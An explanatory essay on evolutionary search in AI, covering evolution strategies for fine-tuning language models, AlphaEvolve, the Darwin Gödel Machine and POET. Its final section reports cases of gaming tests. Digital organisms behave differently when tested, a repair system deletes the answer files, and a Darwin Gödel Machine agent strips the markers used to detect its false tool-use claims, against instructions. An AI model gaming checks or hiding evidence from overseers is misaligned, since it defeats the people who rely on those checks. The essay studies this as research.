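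If the environment changes, a strategy that fitted its old statistics can become harmful. Suppose good years fall from one in two to one in four. The best germination fraction then falls from one third to zero, and a population that still germinates a third of its seeds shrinks by about 12% a year. At that rate a million seeds would be down to one in about a century, so selection would have at most that long to lower the fraction. If the frequency of good years changed every few years, selection would be too slow to follow it. Selection therefore needs regularities that last longer than one generation, and usually many generations.

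Learned models also depend on lasting regularities. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* acknowledges that changing statistics and sudden tipping points make unfamiliar systems very hard to forecast. But an agent that knows what causes the good years can sometimes respond before the statistics change. A farmer who hears that a new dam will dry out her valley can save more of her seed that autumn, while a third of the wild plants' seeds around her will still germinate.

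## Evolutionary search in current AI systems

A desert plant can test a germination fraction only once a year, but a computer can test thousands of candidates in an hour. AI researchers use this speed to evolve neural networks and programs, and their results show how far search gets with and without models. A model can contribute to such a search in three ways. It can propose candidates by making informed changes instead of random ones. It can evaluate them, as a simulator does when engineers test a wing design without building it. It can also be part of what evolves, if the candidates are networks that have already learned about the world.

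### Evolution strategies

The engineer Ingo Rechenberg described an early *evolution strategy* in 1965. It made one changed copy of a design and kept the better of the two, much like the one-parent algorithm for bit strings. The version that researchers now use on neural networks works differently:

1. It makes $N$ copies of a network and adds small random numbers to each copy's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does.
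2. It scores every copy on the task.
3. It moves the original network towards the copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

In symbols,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_N v_N}{N}, \qquad z_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of the original network's parameters, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is the list after one step, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Copy $i$ has parameters $\theta + \sigma v_i$ and score $r_i$, where $v_i$ is a list of random numbers and $\sigma$ sets how large the changes are. Subtracting the average score $\bar{r}$ from $r_i$ and dividing by the standard deviation $s$ gives $z_i$, which is positive for copies that scored above average. The rule contains no description of the task.

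Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived the method in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Using 1,440 processor cores, they took about ten minutes to evolve a network that made a simulated human figure walk. Their method beat a popular reinforcement learning method on 23 Atari games and lost on 28, and it needed more experience. Their networks were small by today's standards, and most researchers assumed that random changes would be useless in a network with billions of parameters.

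In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models, which means training them further for a particular task, with only 30 copies of the model per step. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that make a model's better answers more likely, and gave every method the same number of training examples.

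| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Later findings are more mixed. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that most of this evidence came from one dataset and argues that the method makes models lose other abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes such losses to overfitting and found that models mostly keep their other abilities with suitable settings. It also found that models trained with evolution strategies are more likely than those trained with GRPO to get at least one answer right in several attempts.

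In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made the method much faster. Changing every entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 table of parameters normally takes a million random numbers. Their method, EGGROLL, can do it with 2,000, by multiplying two lists of 1,000 together. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% on Countdown when trained with EGGROLL and 23% when trained with GRPO on the same hardware for the same time. This type of model suits EGGROLL, and the two methods did about equally well with more conventional models. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, have since halved the number of tests that each random change needs.

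### Improvement when every copy is worse

Evolution strategies can improve a network even when every changed copy is worse than the original. Suppose a network has one parameter and scores 70. A copy with the parameter raised by 1 scores 60, and a copy with it lowered by 1 scores 50. The one-parent algorithm would reject both. The update rule gives the copies $z$ values of 1 and −1, so both terms of the sum are positive, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the parameter rises by 0.1. If the scores lie on a parabola, the new score is 70.35.

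*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) reports this happening in practice when language models were fine-tuned on Countdown and small sudokus. For most of the training, hardly any of the randomly changed copies beat the original, yet the original kept improving. Smaller random changes produced more copies that beat the original, but training made less progress because the differences between copies were lost in noise.

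They also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, with its change scaled down to the size of a normal step. This improved the network, but less than averaging did. Each copy's random change points partly in a useful direction and mostly in useless ones. In their simplified analysis, averaging 30 copies keeps the useful part and shrinks the useless parts by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

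Natural selection cannot improve a population whose offspring are all worse than their parents, because the next generation consists of those offspring. An evolution strategy can still improve in this case, because it adopts a network it has never tested, based on a prediction that a small step will help where large steps did relatively well. This crude prediction about scores makes the method a little less blind than its name suggests. Sarkar and colleagues prove that when the random changes are small enough, the average update approaches the *gradient*, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Ordinary training methods calculate this direction from the network's equations.

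### Why pretrained networks are easy to evolve

The language models in these experiments had already learned from enormous amounts of text through gradient-based training, which helps the search. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made random changes to pretrained models of different sizes and counted how many of the changes improved performance on a task. Larger models had a higher proportion of helpful changes.

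Gan and Isola then tried an even simpler search, which makes up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of the original model, keeps the 50 that score best, and combines their answers by vote. There is only one generation, so no improvement builds on another. With the same amount of computation for training, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, although running 50 models takes more computation per answer. They conclude that once a model has good representations, adapting it is easy with any search method.

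A small experiment supports this explanation. A network was trained to continue several kinds of curve, including straight lines and waves, and then 1,000 copies of it were each changed at random. Some of the changed copies continued a new straight line well. When the starting network was untrained, the random changes hardly affected the shape of its predictions, and no copy came close to continuing the line.

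Other researchers doubt that the changed versions are specialists. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model's parameters unchanged and added a random bias to its outputs. On most reasoning tasks this worked at least as well as changing the parameters, so they attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) retested the 20 best of 300 random versions on new mathematics questions. On average, a fifth of them still beat the original model, and for six of the 18 models tested, none did.

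On either explanation, most of the fine-tuned model's ability came from pretraining. Blind changes can sometimes improve a model that is already close to a solution, but they won't get far from scratch. Fine-tuning by evolution strategies therefore shows that blind changes can adjust a system already full of representations, but it is weak evidence that search can do without them.

Evolving a network from scratch is a better test. Sarkar and colleagues did this with a small language model that predicted text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 copies per step, it predicted slightly better than a conventional network of similar dimensions that they trained with a basic gradient method, but it used about 180 times as many hours of processor time. With two copies per step, it did far worse. Blind variation therefore produced a predictive model of text without starting from one.

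### A learned model as the judge

In their 2018 paper *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined an evolution strategy with a learned model to play a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They first trained a network on recordings of random play to predict the game. They then evolved a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions and tested it in the real game. Their best controller survived for an average of 1,092 time steps, above the average of 750 that counted as solving the game.

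However, evolution only worked if a controller's score in the model reflected how well it would play the real game. When Ha and Schmidhuber removed most of the randomness from the model, evolution produced a controller that survived about 2,090 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than random play. With little randomness, the model's monsters often failed to fire, and the controller scored well by exploiting this. Adding randomness made such faults harder to exploit.

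### Language models that propose the changes

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, put the model at the other end of the process. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, with language models in place of mutation:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with some other programs for inspiration.
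3. A language model reads these programs and their scores and writes a change to the parent.
4. The system runs the changed program, scores it and adds it to the database if it is promising.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2.

Step 3 replaces blind variation with much better informed changes. Unlike mutations in a hare's DNA, these changes draw on the language model's extensive training in code and mathematics and on the scores of earlier attempts.

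The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers, which takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in 20%. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* reports that AlphaEvolve found certain rare networks of points and lines with as many as 163 points, while earlier computer searches had stopped at 10.

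ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, needs far fewer attempts. One test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve found a slightly better packing than AlphaEvolve's after about 150 evaluations. The digital organisms needed thousands of generations to evolve a logic function, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

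Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues went further in 2025 with the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which evolves programs that write programs. Each candidate is a coding agent, meaning a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent produces a descendant by editing this code, but not the language model, and the descendant then has to fix real software bugs. The system keeps an archive of agents, including mediocre ones, and any of them can become a parent. The best agent's score on a set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. The system did worse when it always built on the latest agent or didn't let agents improve the way they made changes.

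Several successors have moved away from blind variation by giving the language model a larger role. TTT-Discover (2026) keeps training the model on the problem during the search, so the model's proposals improve along with the programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this training with AlphaEvolve, which leaves the model unchanged, and adapts AlphaEvolve's design to the problem of filling a grid with ones while avoiding forbidden patterns. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites two others. GEPA has a language model use records of failed attempts to rewrite its instructions, and K-Search evolves a world model alongside the programs it writes.

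| System | What proposes changes | What judges them | What evolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies for fine-tuning | Random numbers | Scores on test questions | A network that has already learned from text |
| EGGROLL from scratch | Random numbers | Errors in predicting text | A network that knows nothing at first |
| Ha and Schmidhuber's controller | Random numbers | A learned model of the game | A small controller |
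| AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve | Language models | Mostly running the program | A program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Language models | Programming tests | The code around a language model |

### How much selection contributes

Novikov and colleagues ran *ablations* on AlphaEvolve, removing parts of the system to estimate what each contributes. They tested it on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size. One version had no evolution and gave the language model the same starting program every time. Another used only a small language model. The full system did clearly better than either version, so accumulating improvements and using a good model both matter.

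The computer scientist Ernest Davis noted that Google had not released the system, so nobody outside the company could check this at the time. A comparison of AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, also suggests that the language model matters, although the two systems differ in many other ways. FunSearch used small language models and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

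Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested selection more directly. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with the same language model family and a budget of $20 per problem:

- One method asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best at the end. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems.
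- The other showed the model a random choice of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and asked for new ones. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

Both methods lack the core of natural selection, because they don't favour better programs as parents. They score programs only to pick a winner at the end. The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. But *The Little Scientist* (2026) found something similar on another benchmark, where the best program from each type of search it tested scored between 0.857 and 0.877.

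The information people gave the system often mattered more than its search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing circles include expert hints, such as where to place the larger ones. It found its best packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and the other methods all lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem in a better form, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Letting the model look things up also helps. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that evolution alone raised a score for predicting the properties of molecules from 0.791 to 0.797, while evolution with internet research raised it to 0.815.

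None of these ablations replaced the language model with blind mutation. Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues had already compared the two in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They put faults into a short program and counted how often a single round of changes repaired it. As the number of faults rose, random mutation's success rate fell exponentially, while a language model's fell much more slowly. For instance, if a random change has a 1% chance of repairing each fault, it has a one in ten billion chance of repairing five at once.

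These results don't show exactly how much each component contributes, but they suggest that testing is indispensable, because language models make many bad proposals and the system has to find the good ones. Building on earlier programs helps on some problems. Choosing the fittest parents seems to add little once the model's proposals are good, although natural evolution depends almost entirely on it because variation there is blind. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore evidence for combining models with search, but they lend hardly any support to the claim that models are unnecessary.

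### Three positions on how to build general AI

Researchers disagree about where an AI system's models should come from. LeCun wants to build world models explicitly and use them for planning. Some of the best evidence for his approach comes from V-JEPA 2 (2025), which he and colleagues at Meta trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm. It could then control arms in laboratories it had never seen, moving objects to match a picture of the goal. It chooses each action by trying random sequences of actions in its model, keeping the best and varying them, so even this planner uses a kind of evolutionary search. Danijar Hafner's Dreamer, which also learns an explicit world model, was the first program to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples, a task that takes many steps.

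Others expect models to arise from training on a broad enough range of data, as Zhu suggests may happen when a network learns to predict text. A language model has to predict a consequence to complete "she dropped the glass and it", and an action to complete "it was dark, so she". The Sokoban networks that learned to plan support this position, as does a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on written records of Othello games. The network was never shown a board, but its internal activity showed where the pieces were. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match.

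Models that arise in this way can be unreliable even when the system passes ordinary tests. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers contained many streets that don't exist. When they forced occasional detours, the network often failed to find a new route.

Stanley, Lehman and Clune put more hope in *open-ended search*, which keeps producing new problems and solutions without a fixed final goal. Clune argued in 2019 that the fastest way to general AI may be to build algorithms that generate it, as evolution generated us. With Rui Wang, they tested part of this idea in POET, a system that evolves both simulated two-legged walkers and the obstacle courses they walk on. A walker that does well on one course can move to another. In one run, a walker on flat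 ground had settled on shuffling with a bent knee. Its copy on a course with stumps had to learn to walk upright, then returned to flat ground and outperformed the original. POET produced courses that the same search method couldn't solve when it started on them directly.

POET's designers chose the few kinds of obstacle that make up all its courses. Gideoni and colleagues find a similar limit in code evolution, whose open-endedness they call "confined" because people still write the problem and the scoring function, which affect the results most. Biological evolution used an enormous amount of computation to produce human brains, so Clune's approach needs shortcuts. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which he worked on, shortens the search by starting from a pretrained language model. It therefore provides good evidence for open-ended search with models in it, but little evidence about open-ended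 search alone.

The positions are closer in practice than they sound. LeCun's planner uses search, Clune's search relies on a trained language model, and Zhu points out that explicit models and policies can share the same representations. The positions differ most on tasks where trials are expensive, as in robotics, because a model then has a clear advantage over search in the real world.

### Solutions that exploit the test

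Evolutionary search selects whatever scores well, even when it isn't what the designer wanted. Lehman, Clune and many colleagues collected cases of this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

In one case, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system moved it to a separate test environment, measured how fast it copied itself, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The population's copying rate levelled off for a while, then started to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly afterwards.

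He then gave the test environment the same kind of random inputs as the main one. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The other case is a software repair system called GenProg, which evolves changes to faulty programs and scores them by tests. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still obviously broken. One program had deleted the files with the correct output. The scoring function gave a perfect score when it found nothing to compare, so all the other programs got perfect scores too.

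No organism or program in these cases had a model of the test or intended to deceive. Ofria's organisms behaved differently when tested because those that did left more descendants. Someone who assumes that evading a test requires intent would miss such cases.

Blind variation sometimes does better in this respect. Qiu and colleagues also trained models to give short answers, with a reward based only on length. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless there was a penalty for departing from the original model, while those trained with evolution strategies did not, even without the penalty. The researchers suggest that this is because evolution strategies optimise the average reward of many similar networks, so a trick that works only with exactly the right parameters scores badly. This may protect against fragile tricks, but not against deleting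 the answer file, which would work for many slightly different programs.

Using a language model to propose changes doesn't remove the problem either. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine had to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests. The researchers detected false claims with the help of markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to. The researchers found out because the system records every agent and the changes that produced it.

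Such a record shows what changed, and a language model can also explain why it proposed a change, whereas blind mutation has no reasons to record. If a planner uses an explicit model, a supervisor can also see its planned actions and their predicted effects, and can stop a bad plan before it is carried out. A candidate from a blind search has no plan to inspect, so the supervisor has to run it or study how it works. If the candidate is a general agent, she may be able to extract a model from its policy, but this is still impractical for large systems.

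How much this matters depends on what the search produces. Anyone can check with algebra that AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications give the right answer, however the system found them. A robot's controller or a chatbot usually has no such proof, so its developers have to rely on tests, including some that the search has already selected it to pass.
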